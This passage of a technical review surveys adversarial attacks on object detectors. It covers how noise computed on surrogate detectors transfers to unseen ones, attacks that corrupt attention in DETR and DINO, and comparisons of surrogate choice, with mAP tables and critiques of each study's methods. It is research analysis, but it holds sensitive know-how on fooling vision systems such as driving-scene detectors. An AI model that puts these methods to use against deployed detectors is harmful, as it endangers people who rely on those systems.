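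Newer attacks on anchor-free surrogates have transferred far better. Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, computed noise on YOLOv8n, which has no prior boxes, with a budget of 10/255. One of their attacks cut Faster R-CNN from 33.7 to 3.2 mAP and SSD from 24.9 to 8.3. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, cut Faster R-CNN from 27.9 to 5.3 with noise from the larger YOLOv8x, although their method adds more noise when the surrogate is larger. The modest transfer from CenterNet is therefore probably due more to the faint noise and early stopping than to the lack of prior boxes.

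CenterNet also resembles older detectors more than the term "anchor-free" suggests. Zhou and colleagues themselves compare a centre point to "a single shape-agnostic anchor". Like SSD, CenterNet scores every position on a grid for every class. The results show that a surrogate needs neither boxes of preset shapes nor an RPN, but the attack could still be exploiting a dense grid of scores that both detectors share. DETR, which has no such grid, would be a stricter test.

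## Attacking the attention of detection transformers

DETR lacks the dense grid of scores that CenterNet shares with older detectors, but the attention weights in its encoder give attackers a new target. Attacks on these weights are extremely effective when the attacker has full access to the detector. It is much less clear whether they work against an unseen detector, because the only direct transfer test used two detectors with the same backbone.

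### What noise from convolutional detectors does to DETR

When Yahn and colleagues introduced their attack, AFOG, they collected published results for DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone (DETR-R50) and for a detector with a Swin transformer backbone. The table gives mAP under five of the attacks they list, all of which come from work on convolutional detectors and had a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Steps | DETR-R50 | Swin |
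|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| DAG | 50 | 28.6 | 50.7 |
| UEA | 50 | 28.5 | 50.7 |
| RAD | 10 | 27.2 | 47.2 |
| R-AP | 50 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
| GHFD | 50 | 12.7 | 42.3 |

Yahn and colleagues copied the attacked scores from the GHFD paper, but the clean scores in the table come from their own tests, so the size of each drop is only approximate. This matters most for Swin, which is a backbone and not a complete detector. They tested it in a version of DINO, a successor to DETR, but the GHFD paper may have used a different detector with a different clean score. Yahn and colleagues describe the surrogate for RAD, UEA and GHFD as a Faster R-CNN and don't name its backbone.

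If the reported figures are taken at face value, DAG, UEA and RAD each removed about a third of DETR's accuracy, and GHFD removed 70%. The Swin detector lost only 11 to 26%. Yahn and colleagues conclude that surrogate attacks transfer poorly to targets with a different architecture. That no longer holds for DETR, because AugTrans and OSFD have since brought its accuracy close to zero with noise generated on a Faster R-CNN and less than a third of the budget. OSFD damaged DETR about as much as it damaged convolutional detectors with a ResNet backbone, but it did less damage to a Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone. The resistance therefore seems to come more from an unfamiliar backbone than from attention in the encoder.

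The figures are also a poor basis for judging AFOG, which left the two detectors at 4.1 and 7.3. Yahn and colleagues count the 7.3 as an 83% improvement over GHFD, the next strongest attack on Swin. But GHFD had no access to the Swin detector's weights, whereas AFOG computed its noise on the detector it was attacking.

### A patch that draws every query: Attention-Fool

Lovisotto and colleagues put a small patch near the top left corner of the image and try to make every position in the encoder attend to it. Any weight that the patch gains comes at the expense of the real objects. Their attack, Attention-Fool, maximises

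$$L_{\text{att}}=\max_h\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}B^{h}_{j\,i^*}.$$

Here $B^h_{j\,i^*}$ is the pre-softmax attention score between the query at position $j$ and the key at position $i^*$ in head $h$. The patch is at $i^*$, and $n$ is the number of positions. For DETR, Lovisotto and colleagues use only the first encoder layer, because they expected the step from backbone to encoder to be especially fragile.

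One key can attract almost every query because, in a trained transformer, the queries tend to lie close together in one cluster and the keys in another, far away. If an attacker moves a single key towards the queries, it becomes the best match for most of them at once. Projection matrices with large norms make this easier because they magnify small changes in the input. In DETR's encoder, training increases the maximum factor by which the combined query and key projection can stretch a vector from about 1.3 to between 8 and 50, depending on the layer.

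An ordinary attack on the detector's output could in principle find the same weakness, since its gradient also passes through the attention weights, but in practice the softmax makes it hard to find. Suppose 1,000 positions share the attention equally, so each has a weight of 0.001. Raising one position's score by 1 lifts its weight only to 0.0027, while raising it by 7 lifts the weight to 0.52. The first step hardly affects the output, so an optimiser that follows the output's gradient may never reach the seventh, whereas the raw score rises by the same amount with every step.

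Lovisotto and colleagues compared the part of the gradient that passes through DETR's attention weights with the part that passes through the content those weights combine. In most encoder layers, the attention-weight part was typically between a fourteenth and a thirtieth of the content part, though it was about a fifth in the first layer and a ninth in the last. Projected gradient descent keeps only the sign of the total gradient, so the larger part usually determines whether a pixel's value increases or decreases.

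They tested the attack on 100 COCO images, using 1,000 steps and a loss that pushes DETR toward predicting no objects. The table gives mAP for 64-by-64-pixel patches, which cover less than 0.64% of the image. "DC5" marks models whose last feature map has twice the resolution.

| Detector | Clean | Output loss | Attention loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 21.0 |
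| DETR-R50-DC5 | 54.3 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| DETR-R101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| DETR-R101-DC5 | 56.7 | 34.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

The attention loss did more damage than the output loss on all four models, although it contains no term for detection. With smaller patches, it did better in five of eight comparisons, and the three exceptions all had a ResNet-50 backbone. Yahn and colleagues list 21.0 for Attention-Fool and 4.1 for AFOG, but the 21.0 is for the most robust model, which scored 53.0 on these 100 images before the attack, not 42.1.

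The patch is tiny, and the evaluation ignores any object or detection that lies mostly under it, so these results can't be explained by the patch covering objects up, which accounted for much of the effect of the invisibility patches. The patch must mainly affect objects whose own pixels are unchanged, and attention is the obvious route. Lovisotto and colleagues also traced the effect to the single position under the patch. Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that attention itself can fail, at least in detectors where every position attends to every other.

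However, they optimised and tested each patch on the same model. To transfer to DETR-R101, a patch made on DETR-R50 would have to move the right key towards the right queries under DETR-R101's own learned projections, and they did not test whether it does.

### AFOG attacks the output, not the attention

The attention in AFOG's full name, Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient, is the attack's own learned mask. At step $k$ the altered image is

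$$x_k=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x+A_k\circ P_k\big),$$

where $P_k$ is the noise, $A_k$ is the mask, $\circ$ multiplies them pixel by pixel and $\Pi$ keeps the result within the budget. The mask starts at 1 everywhere. The loss compares the detector's boxes and class scores with those for the clean image, and its gradient updates both the mask and the noise. It contains no term for the detector's attention weights. With full access, AFOG also cut the convolutional SSD300 from 76.1 to 0.5 on PASCAL VOC.

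The chain rule shows what the mask learns. Ignoring the projection,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=P\circ\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}.$$

If the noise at a pixel is +4 and the gradient there is positive, the noise already helps the attack, so the mask rises and the change grows beyond 4. If the gradient is negative, the noise hinders the attack and the mask shrinks it. The noise update uses only the sign of its gradient, but the mask update also uses the size. AFOG's gains may therefore come partly from a better optimiser rather than from finding vulnerable regions. Despite the mask, AFOG changed about 97% of the pixels in attacks on DETR-R50.

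Most of AFOG's strength comes from the underlying attack. The mask adds 15% on average, and a gain of that size on DETR-R50 would mean an mAP of about 4.8 without the mask, compared with 4.1 with it.

AFOG was much weaker on two of the twelve detection transformers. It reduced DETA's score from 62.9 to 25.6 and AlignDETR's from 51.4 to 18.1, while AFOG-V, a variant that pushes the detector towards an empty list of objects, reduced them to 3.7 and 1.6. DETA, the model from *NMS Strikes Back*, brought back overlap-based matching, which allows several high-scoring candidates on one object. Standard AFOG attacks the detections that the clean image produced, so other candidates can presumably take their place. AFOG-V avoids this problem by aiming for no detections at all. The same replacement problem made attacks on prior boxes difficult, and it seems to return in transformers once their training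 stops penalising duplicates.

Yahn and colleagues also looked at the encoder's attention during the attack. At first, a point on an elephant attended to the rest of the elephant, but by the eighth step this pattern had disappeared. The pattern survived in images where the attack failed. This fits the idea that disrupting attention causes detection to fail, but the disrupted attention could equally be a symptom. The encoder computes its attention weights from the backbone's features, so any attack that corrupts the features will also disrupt the weights.

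### Pushing the encoder's attention towards a wrong pattern

*Corrupting Attention*, which Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues posted in August 2026, describes an attack that optimises the attention directly with faint noise. It first runs the detector on the clean image and keeps every detection with a score above 0.5. Let $O$ be the set of encoder positions inside those boxes. For each of these positions, the attack takes its row of raw attention scores, builds a corrupted version of that row, and keeps the corrupted version fixed as a target. It then uses projected gradient descent to minimise

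$$L=\frac{1}{H\,|O|\,S}\sum_{m=1}^{H}\sum_{t\in O}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big(Z^{(m)}_{ts}(x+\delta)-Z^{*(m)}_{ts}\Big)^2 .$$

$H$ is the number of attention heads and $S$ the number of positions. $Z^{(m)}_{ts}$ is the score that position $t$ gives to position $s$ in head $m$, $Z^*$ is the target and $\delta$ is the noise. The attack uses only the final encoder layer and runs for ten steps with a budget of 8/255.

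Jayasundara and colleagues tried four target patterns. The table shows each one applied to the row of scores 2, 1, 0 from the earlier softmax example. The last two columns give mAP when the attacker has full access to the detector.

| Target pattern | What happens to the scores | New scores | New weights | DETR-R50 | DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
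| Random noise | | | | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Dispersion | All become 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking | Each is subtracted from the highest | 0, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak suppression | The lowest becomes the highest, the rest become the lowest | 0, 0, 2 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Permutation | A random shuffle | for example 1, 0, 2 | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 | 2.58 | 9.22 |

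Dispersion makes each object position attend equally to every part of the image, so every position receives the same average. The other three patterns direct attention to the wrong places. All four almost entirely prevent DETR-R50 from detecting objects, while random noise of the same strength lowers its score by about two points.

The attacks are much stronger when the loss is applied to the raw attention scores rather than the weights. When Jayasundara and colleagues applied the same loss after the softmax, dispersion left DETR-R50 at 7.96 instead of 0.97, and re-ranking left it at 7.45 instead of 1.28. They attributed the difference to weak gradients, as Lovisotto and colleagues had.

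Weak gradients can't be the whole explanation, because projected gradient descent ignores the size of the gradient. A loss on the weights also changes how much each position contributes to the gradient. If a position has weight $a$, the slope of that weight with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.001 for a weight of 0.001. The gradient therefore comes mostly from a few dominant positions and very little from the other thousand or so, whereas with a loss on the raw scores, equal errors contribute equally.

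The choice of layer mattered less. Applying dispersion to one of the first five encoder layers left DETR-R50 between 2.57 and 7.36, and applying it to all six gave 1.03, no better than the last layer alone. Jayasundara and colleagues suggest that the last layer works best because it feeds the decoder directly. The gradient of a loss on the last layer also passes back through all the earlier layers, so the attack can exploit weaknesses anywhere in the encoder.

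### Attention that reads only a few points

DETR's successors Deformable DETR and DINO use a cheaper mechanism called deformable attention. A query no longer compares itself with every position. Instead, the network predicts a few points for it to read and a weight for each:

$$\text{output}_q=\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_{qk}\;x\big(p_q+\Delta p_{qk}\big).$$

Here $x(\cdot)$ is the feature map, $p_q$ is a reference point for query $q$, $\Delta p_{qk}$ is the predicted offset to its $k$-th point, and $A_{qk}$ is the weight of that point. The number of points $K$ is small, for example 4. A patch in the corner can't draw attention from every query by producing a better key, because most queries don't sample any points there.

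*Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues, 2025) attacks the points that deformable attention samples. In the strongest version, one patch makes the network move its points to a second patch, which carries noise that raises the detector's ordinary training loss. The first patch is optimised to minimise the squared distance between each point and the second patch while raising the attention scores. With patches covering less than 1% of the image, AP on COCO fell to 0%. In one test in the paper's supplement, an older attack on ordinary attention lowered Deformable DETR's AP from 50% on clean images to 40.5%, while the two-patch attack lowered it to 0.1%. Pushing the points away from a chosen spot worked about as well as pulling them towards it (3.2% and 5.5% AP), so disrupting the points evidently matters more than where they end up. An earlier version of the paper, *Attention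 Deficit is Ordered!* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023), specifies that the attacker has full access to the detector and mentions attacks through a surrogate only as a possibility.

Alam and colleagues also report that faint noise over the whole image had no effect on Deformable DETR, whose AP stayed at 50% with a budget of 8/255. AFOG later cut AP from 44.5 to 4.8 on the same type of detector with that budget. Different units may explain part of the discrepancy. Alam and colleagues rescale their images before applying the limit, and if the limit applies to the rescaled values, 8/255 allows a change of only about 2 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. But even their budget of 32/255, which would be roughly 7 on that scale, left AP at 50%. Their noise was probably also either poorly optimised or a single pattern for all images, so the result is not good evidence that these detectors resist faint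 noise.

Jayasundara and colleagues leave the sampling points in place and corrupt only the attention weights. The loss is the same, with the $K$ points replacing the $S$ positions. This may explain why the patterns rank differently on DINO. Dispersion averages over a few points predicted from the query, many of them probably on the object, so the result is still useful. A random shuffle of four weights leaves any given weight in place a quarter of the time. Re-ranking always gives the largest weight to the point that had the smallest, and it was the most effective pattern on DINO-Swin-L.

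### Does attention fail, or do the features?

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude from the four patterns that the weakness lies in the attention. Their experiments show that a loss on attention scores breaks detection transformers very effectively, but not that incorrect attention causes the failure.

The noise can change the scores only by changing the features from which the encoder computes them. For example, dispersion drives all the scores of an object position to zero, which requires the position's query to shrink or become nearly orthogonal to every key. The decoder later receives features that passed through the same damaged positions. Unlike Lovisotto and colleagues' patch, the noise also covers the objects, so it can ruin their features directly, without relying on attention.

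Deformable attention computes each sampling point's raw score as a linear function of the query position's own features, without comparing positions. A squared error on those scores is therefore almost the same as a loss on the features themselves.

One could separate the explanations by mixing two runs of the network. Giving the encoder clean features but attention weights from the attacked image would show how much harm attention does alone, and combining attacked features with clean attention weights would show how much the features do. A feature loss with the same budget and number of steps would be a useful control, since the paper compares its attack only with attacks that use other losses. Jayasundara and colleagues leave the cause of the vulnerability to future work.

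Their comparison with AFOG is also less one-sided than it looks, because they include only its standard version, and Yahn and colleagues had reported better results for AFOG-V on most models. The table compares the three by mAP under full access and a budget of 8/255.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Attention attack (dispersion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
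| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

The attention attack is clearly the strongest on the two DETR models, where every position attends to every other. On every DINO model in the table, AFOG-V beats dispersion without using the attention scores. Re-ranking beats AFOG-V on DINO-Swin-L, at 1.44 against 2.4, but Jayasundara and colleagues report this for only one DINO model. Attacking attention directly therefore has a large advantage only against the original kind of attention, which DETR uses.

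### The transfer test between DETR and DINO

All of these results assume full access to the attacked model. To test transfer, Jayasundara and colleagues computed noise on DETR-R50 and applied it to DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone (DINO-R50), then did the reverse. They used dispersion in both directions.

| Surrogate | Target | Target's clean mAP | AFOG | Attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | DINO-R50 | 49.2 | 17.81 | 12.19 |
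| DINO-R50 | DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 13.20 | 12.35 |

The noise transferred well, removing 75% of DINO's accuracy and 71% of DETR's. The attention attack beat AFOG by more than five points on DINO but by less than one on DETR. The gap on DETR is small enough that the random starting noise could explain it, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

The noise could have transferred by damaging features that both detectors' ResNet-50 backbones produce, although Jayasundara and colleagues present the result as transfer between two kinds of attention. In that case, the attention scores were just a convenient quantity to optimise. The two detectors compute their attention weights differently, and AFOG's noise also transferred in both directions even though its loss doesn't involve attention. Separating the two explanations would require targets that share either encoder attention or the backbone with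 DETR-R50, but not both. For example, DINO-Swin-L has encoder attention but a different backbone, while a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 has the same backbone but no attention.

AugTrans suggests that an attack doesn't need to target attention to transfer to these detectors. Its noise came from a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and left DETR at 2.8 and DINO at 5.4, well below the results in the table, even though its budget was smaller (5/255). But it used 160 steps and random transformations, while the attention attack used ten steps and no transformations, so the comparison doesn't show that attention is a poor target. The attention attack might transfer much better with the same number of steps and transformations.

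### Within the DETR family and out to Faster R-CNN

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu ran a test similar to the missing Faster R-CNN test in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024; published in *Applied Intelligence* in 2026). They computed noise on four versions of DETR and tested it on the other versions and on a Faster R-CNN. Their projected gradient descent attack used only the class loss and did not target attention. It ran for ten steps with a limit of 10/255.

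Within the DETR family, the noise transferred almost completely. They measure transfer as

$$TR=\frac{\text{points of AP lost by the target}}{\text{points of AP lost by the surrogate}},$$

and from DETR-R50 to DETR-R101 this ratio was 106%. DETR-R50 lost 32.5 points, so DETR-R101 must have lost about 34.5, which leaves it at roughly 9.0. Noise computed on DETR-R101 itself left it at 8.6. For this attack, an attacker who had the wrong DETR was hardly worse off than one who had the right one.

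Such transfer isn't guaranteed. Yahn and colleagues cite a result for EBAD, an attack that uses several surrogates, in which noise from one DETR left another scoring 34.9. The attack used about the same budget and number of steps as Nazeri and colleagues did.

The ratio fell to 55% when noise from DETR-R50 was applied to Faster R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN is an R50-FPN model, so it has the same type of backbone as DETR-R50. If the backbone determined how well noise transfers, DETR-R50's noise should have worked better on this detector than on DETR-R101, which has a deeper backbone, but it worked much worse. This is evidence against the view that shared backbone features explain transfer, and it suggests that the explanation is something the DETR models have in common, such as their attention, queries or training.

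A second comparison in the same data counts against a simple backbone explanation. The table shows how many points Faster R-CNN lost on COCO, calculated from the transfer ratios in brackets. FGSM takes a single large gradient step, and C&W searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong class.

| Attack | From DETR-R50 | From DETR-R50-DC5 | From DETR-R101-DC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.5 (67%) | 8.7 (70%) | 9.1 (71%) |
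| PGD | 17.8 (55%) | 17.5 (52%) | 18.3 (51%) |
| C&W | 21.0 (67%) | 23.1 (69%) | 23.2 (68%) |

Noise from the ResNet-101 surrogate damaged the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN as much as noise from the two ResNet-50 surrogates did. Matching the backbone exactly therefore brought no benefit. All the backbones are ResNets, though, so features shared by the whole family could still explain the transfer that did occur.

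In the table, the other two attacks lowered Faster R-CNN's score by at least twice as many points as FGSM did, although Nazeri and colleagues conclude that FGSM transfers best to that detector. Their conclusion is roughly true of the ratio, but FGSM did so little harm to its own surrogate that a high ratio is weak evidence of transfer.

The backbone explanation could still hold, because DETR reads only the backbone's last and coarsest feature map, while R50-FPN also uses finer maps from earlier layers. Noise optimised on DETR needs to damage those earlier maps only as far as this helps damage the last one, so Faster R-CNN may keep enough intact features to find many of the objects. In the other direction, noise from a Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid would damage everything that DETR uses, which would fit its strong transfer to DETR in the AugTrans tests. Huang and colleagues found a different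 asymmetry with patches, which transferred better from Deformable DETR to YOLO than in the reverse direction. Testing the same DETR noise on a Faster R-CNN that uses only the last map would show whether the pyramid is responsible.

An attack fitted more closely to DETR transferred less well to Faster R-CNN. Nazeri and colleagues designed it to also use the box losses from DETR's intermediate decoder layers. Its transfer ratio was 87 to 99.5% within the DETR family but only 43.5% on Faster R-CNN, the lowest they report for that target on COCO.

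On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, the ratios for Faster R-CNN were higher, between 72 and 106%. These ratios exaggerate the improvement in transfer because they compare points lost, and the retrained Faster R-CNN started at 55.3 points, compared with 37.8 for DETR-R50. Under projected gradient descent, DETR-R50 lost 88% of its accuracy and Faster R-CNN lost 47%, so the gap between the two designs remained.

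## Which surrogate detectors give attacks that transfer

An attacker can download dozens of trained detectors and must choose one as the surrogate, the model used to compute the attack. Most experiments so far have compared attacks rather than surrogates. A few computed the same attack on several detectors, and their results conflict. In a 2020 comparison, SSD was the best surrogate and Faster R-CNN the worst. In 2023, another group concluded that two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN make better surrogates. The number of stages probably explains neither result. The surrogate's similarity to the target and how well the attacker optimises the noise seem to matter more.

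### Why results from different papers are hard to compare

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, argue that published figures don't allow a fair comparison of attacks, because researchers use different detectors, images, metrics and numbers of steps. Even two groups that both test a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 may have different weights, since software libraries supply their own trained versions and sometimes update them. Nguyen and colleagues took all their weights from one library, MMDetection, and reported the share of clean accuracy that each detector lost:

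$$\text{drop}=\left(1-\frac{\text{mAP under attack}}{\text{mAP on clean images}}\right)\times 100\%.$$

A detector that falls from 80 to 60 and one that falls from 40 to 30 both lose 25% of their score, although the first loses twice as many points.

The meaning of mAP can change even within a paper. Nguyen and colleagues define it as an average over several IoU thresholds, but in their largest transfer test they use only the 0.5 threshold to report the drops for all objects together. They use the average for the drops on small, medium and large objects.

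Random noise with the same budget as the attack, 10/255, lowered mAP by 1.9 to 5.9%, depending on the detector. Without this control, a reader could easily mistake a 5% drop for weak transfer.

Shared training is harder to control for. Many detectors are trained on COCO, and two that use a ResNet-50 backbone may also have started from the same pretrained weights. Good transfer between them wouldn't show that the attack works on a detector whose ResNet-50 was trained from scratch.

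### SSD as the best surrogate

Chow and colleagues computed untargeted TOG noise on five detectors and tested each set of altered images on the other four. They computed the noise in ten steps, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC, with bold marking results where the noise was computed on the same detector it attacked.

| Surrogate | Image size | YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | YOLOv3, MobileNet | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
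|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 83.43 | 71.84 | 76.11 | 79.83 | 67.37 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 416 | **0.56** | 60.13 | 72.70 | 73.86 | 55.57 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 416 | 74.62 | **0.43** | 73.27 | 75.27 | 59.1 |
| SSD300 | 300 | 56.87 | 42.85 | **0.86** | 38.79 | 50.36 |
| SSD512 | 512 | 56.21 | 46.00 | 58.00 | **0.74** | 35.98 |
| Faster R-CNN | 600 | 79.47 | 68.60 | 75.80 | 78.09 | **2.64** |

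Noise from SSD300 reduced the other four detectors' accuracy by 37% on average. The average reduction was 35% for noise from SSD512, 11% and 8% for the two YOLOv3 models, and only 3% for Faster R-CNN. SSD and YOLOv3 are both one-stage detectors, so having one stage doesn't by itself make a detector a good surrogate.

The noise generated with SSD was no stronger than the noise from the other surrogates. The largest change to a pixel was the same for every surrogate, and the typical change, calculated from Chow and colleagues' distortion figures, was about 5 on the 0 to 255 scale for each.

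Image size is a better candidate, because the noise must still work after the image is resized for the target. Chow and colleagues computed noise on Faster R-CNN at 600 by 600 pixels and tested it on the same model at other sizes.

| Image size | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 65.33 | 67.85 | 68.00 | 67.37 | 67.91 | 67.76 |
| mAP under TOG | 50.15 | 29.50 | 15.07 | 2.64 | 6.84 | 3.86 |

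At 300 pixels, Faster R-CNN lost only 23% of its accuracy to noise made with its own weights. That the noise failed on SSD300, which works at that size, is therefore weak evidence about the two designs. But image size can't explain why SSD512 lost just 2%, because the noise still removed most of Faster R-CNN's accuracy at 500 pixels, which is almost the size SSD512 works at.

Image size doesn't explain SSD's lead over YOLOv3 either, since YOLOv3's image size lies between those of the two SSD models. These tests may also understate the effect of resizing, because Chow and colleagues chose the resizing method that they found preserved the noise best, which was copying the nearest pixel.

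The surrogates also differ in the loss being attacked, because TOG raises each one's own training loss. SSD's loss, for example, has no separate objectness term, while Faster R-CNN's covers both an RPN and a second stage. The comparison also includes only one two-stage detector, Faster R-CNN. DAG and R-AP, computed on that same Faster R-CNN, lowered the other detectors' accuracy by no more than 4%.

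### LGP and the case for two-stage surrogates

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, reached the opposite conclusion with an attack called LGP. (The lead author is a different Li from TransRPN's.) LGP needs no RPN or prior boxes. For each real object, it selects the five candidate boxes that overlap the object most and the five with the highest scores, before non-maximum suppression. At every later step it finds the boxes that best match this original selection, so that the attack doesn't lose track of an object when its boxes shift. It then minimises

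$$L=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(L^{\text{shape}}_n+L^{\text{loc}}_n\big)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}L^{\text{class}}_n,$$

where $N$ is the number of selected boxes. On COCO, the shape loss pulls each box towards a tenth of its width and height. The location loss rewards low overlap with the real object and a large distance between the two centres. The class loss raises the background score.

LGP penalizes visible changes instead of using a fixed budget. The penalty is weaker on objects the detector can still find, so the noise is concentrated there.

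The first table gives mAP on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5. TOOD is a one-stage detector.

| Surrogate | Design | Faster R-CNN | TOOD | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51.0 | 51.8 | 60.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | **1.5** | 13.7 | 25.8 |
| TOOD | One-stage | 17.8 | **5.9** | 24.1 |
| Deformable DETR | Transformer | about 39 | about 39 | **12.3** |

The values in the published row for Deformable DETR seem to be out of order. The row lists 12.3 under Faster R-CNN, but elsewhere the paper gives 12.3 as Deformable DETR's score under its own attack. The other two values, 39.4 and 38.6, are close enough that their order makes little difference.

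Li and colleagues repeated the test on DOTA, a set of aerial photographs in which the boxes can be rotated.

| Surrogate | Design | Oriented R-CNN | S²A-Net | AO2-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 83.3 | 81.2 | 85.0 |
| Oriented R-CNN | Two-stage | **4.0** | 24.7 | 32.3 |
| S²A-Net | One-stage | 38.7 | **5.2** | 37.0 |
| AO2-DETR | Transformer | 51.5 | 49.5 | **8.5** |

On DOTA, noise from the two-stage surrogate removed 66% of the other two detectors' accuracy on average, clearly more than the 55% for the one-stage surrogate. On COCO the averages were 66% and 63%, and the one-stage TOOD was slightly better than the two-stage Faster R-CNN against Deformable DETR. The gap between the convolutional and transformer surrogates was much larger. Noise from the transformers removed only about 24% of the other detectors' accuracy on COCO and 39% on DOTA.

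Li and colleagues attribute the two-stage detectors' success as surrogates to their better candidate boxes. Their evidence is an ablation on Faster R-CNN, in which attacking the selected boxes, about 34 per image, reduced its mAP to 1.5. Attacking all 2,000 or so candidates reduced it to 3.1, and attacking only the final detections reduced it to 3.2. The choice of boxes therefore matters on the surrogate, but they didn't measure transfer in this ablation. Good candidates also can't be enough to make a good surrogate, because Deformable DETR had the highest clean accuracy of the three COCO detectors and was the worst surrogate.

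They also suggest that more visible noise transfers better. On COCO, the noise made on Deformable DETR was indeed the faintest of the three by their measure of image difference. But on DOTA, the noise made on AO2-DETR was the most visible of the three and still transferred worst.

### What separates the two results

The strongest evidence that two-stage surrogates are not generally weak comes from TOG. When Li and colleagues ran TOG on a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN, the noise cut the score of the one-stage detector ATSS from 54.0 to 20.0 (a 63% drop) and that of the anchor-free FCOS from 54.0 to 27.5 (49%). In Chow and colleagues' test, the same attack on the same kind of surrogate never lowered a target's score by more than 5%.

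The two tests differ in several ways. Li and colleagues used only ResNet-family backbones for their surrogate and targets, while Chow and colleagues mixed VGG16, Darknet and MobileNet. Li and colleagues also used TOG's vanishing version and matched the attacks by image quality instead of budget.

The backbones can't be the whole reason. In the OSFD experiments, TOG with momentum and random resizing, run on a Faster R-CNN, produced noise that removed two thirds of the accuracy of a YOLOv3 with a Darknet backbone. A Faster R-CNN can evidently be a good surrogate for YOLOv3 when the attacker takes more care to avoid overfitting. OSFD's own noise transferred about equally well from Faster R-CNN and from the one-stage VFNet.

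Matching the strength of the noise also changes DAG's ranking. DAG had transferred poorly in earlier tests, several of which used very faint noise. At the image quality Li and colleagues chose, DAG left FCOS at 10.6, compared with 10.9 for LGP, and damaged two of the other three targets more than LGP did. Li and colleagues suggest that DAG transfers well because it accepts any wrong label, whereas LGP pushes every object toward the background label.

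These results still don't fully agree with those of other groups. Li and colleagues used the images from the PRFA comparison, where two attacks on a Faster R-CNN's box loss had left ATSS at 39 and 48. In their test, plain PGD on the surrogate's class scores left it at 29.5, and PGD on its box positions left it at 17.8. Two groups' results can therefore differ by 20 points or more even with the same images, target design and type of surrogate.

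### ResNet surrogates reach most targets

In 2022, Liang and colleagues tested adversarial noise from three surrogate detectors on nine targets. The surrogates were Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, the one-stage detector GFL with a modified ResNet, and SSD with VGG16. Noise transferred well between detectors of the same type, and noise from the ResNet-based surrogates worked on most of the targets. They published these results only as a plot, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are.

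One of the ResNet surrogates has two stages and the other has one, which again suggests that the number of stages is not decisive. But the finding partly reflects the choice of targets. Liang and colleagues surveyed more than 40 detectors and found that over 80% had a backbone from the ResNet series. A ResNet surrogate will do well against such targets simply because it resembles most of them. The choice of targets may also explain why VGG16 did better in TransRPN's tests, which included many MobileNet targets.

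The distinction hardly matters to an attacker who knows nothing about the target. If most deployed detectors use a ResNet backbone, a ResNet is a sensible first guess, though its advantage would shrink as other backbones became more common.

### Forty-nine pairs under one protocol

Nguyen and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, using seven detectors as both surrogates and targets. They applied the ensemble attack EBAD with one surrogate at a time and a perturbation budget of 10/255. The table gives percentage drops in mAP on 500 COCO images. The random-noise column comes from a separate test on 5,000 images. GLIP is a newer detector that also learned from text, and its range covers four versions with a Swin-T backbone.

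| Target | Random noise | Average of the six other surrogates | Best other surrogate | Its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 5.9 | 10.0 | RetinaNet, 14.0 | 17.4 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 5.8 | 11.1 | Faster R-CNN, 19.1 | 27.4 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 4.4 | 6.6 | RetinaNet, 7.7 | 18.3 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 7.9 | RetinaNet, 8.8 | 8.0 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 2.8 | 5.1 | YOLOv3 with MobileNet, 6.2 | 22.8 |
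| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 2.4 | 4.4 | YOLOv3 with Darknet-53, 7.6 | 43.4 |
| GLIP, Swin-T | 3.3–4.1 | 4.6 | FCOS, 5.3 | 14.9 |

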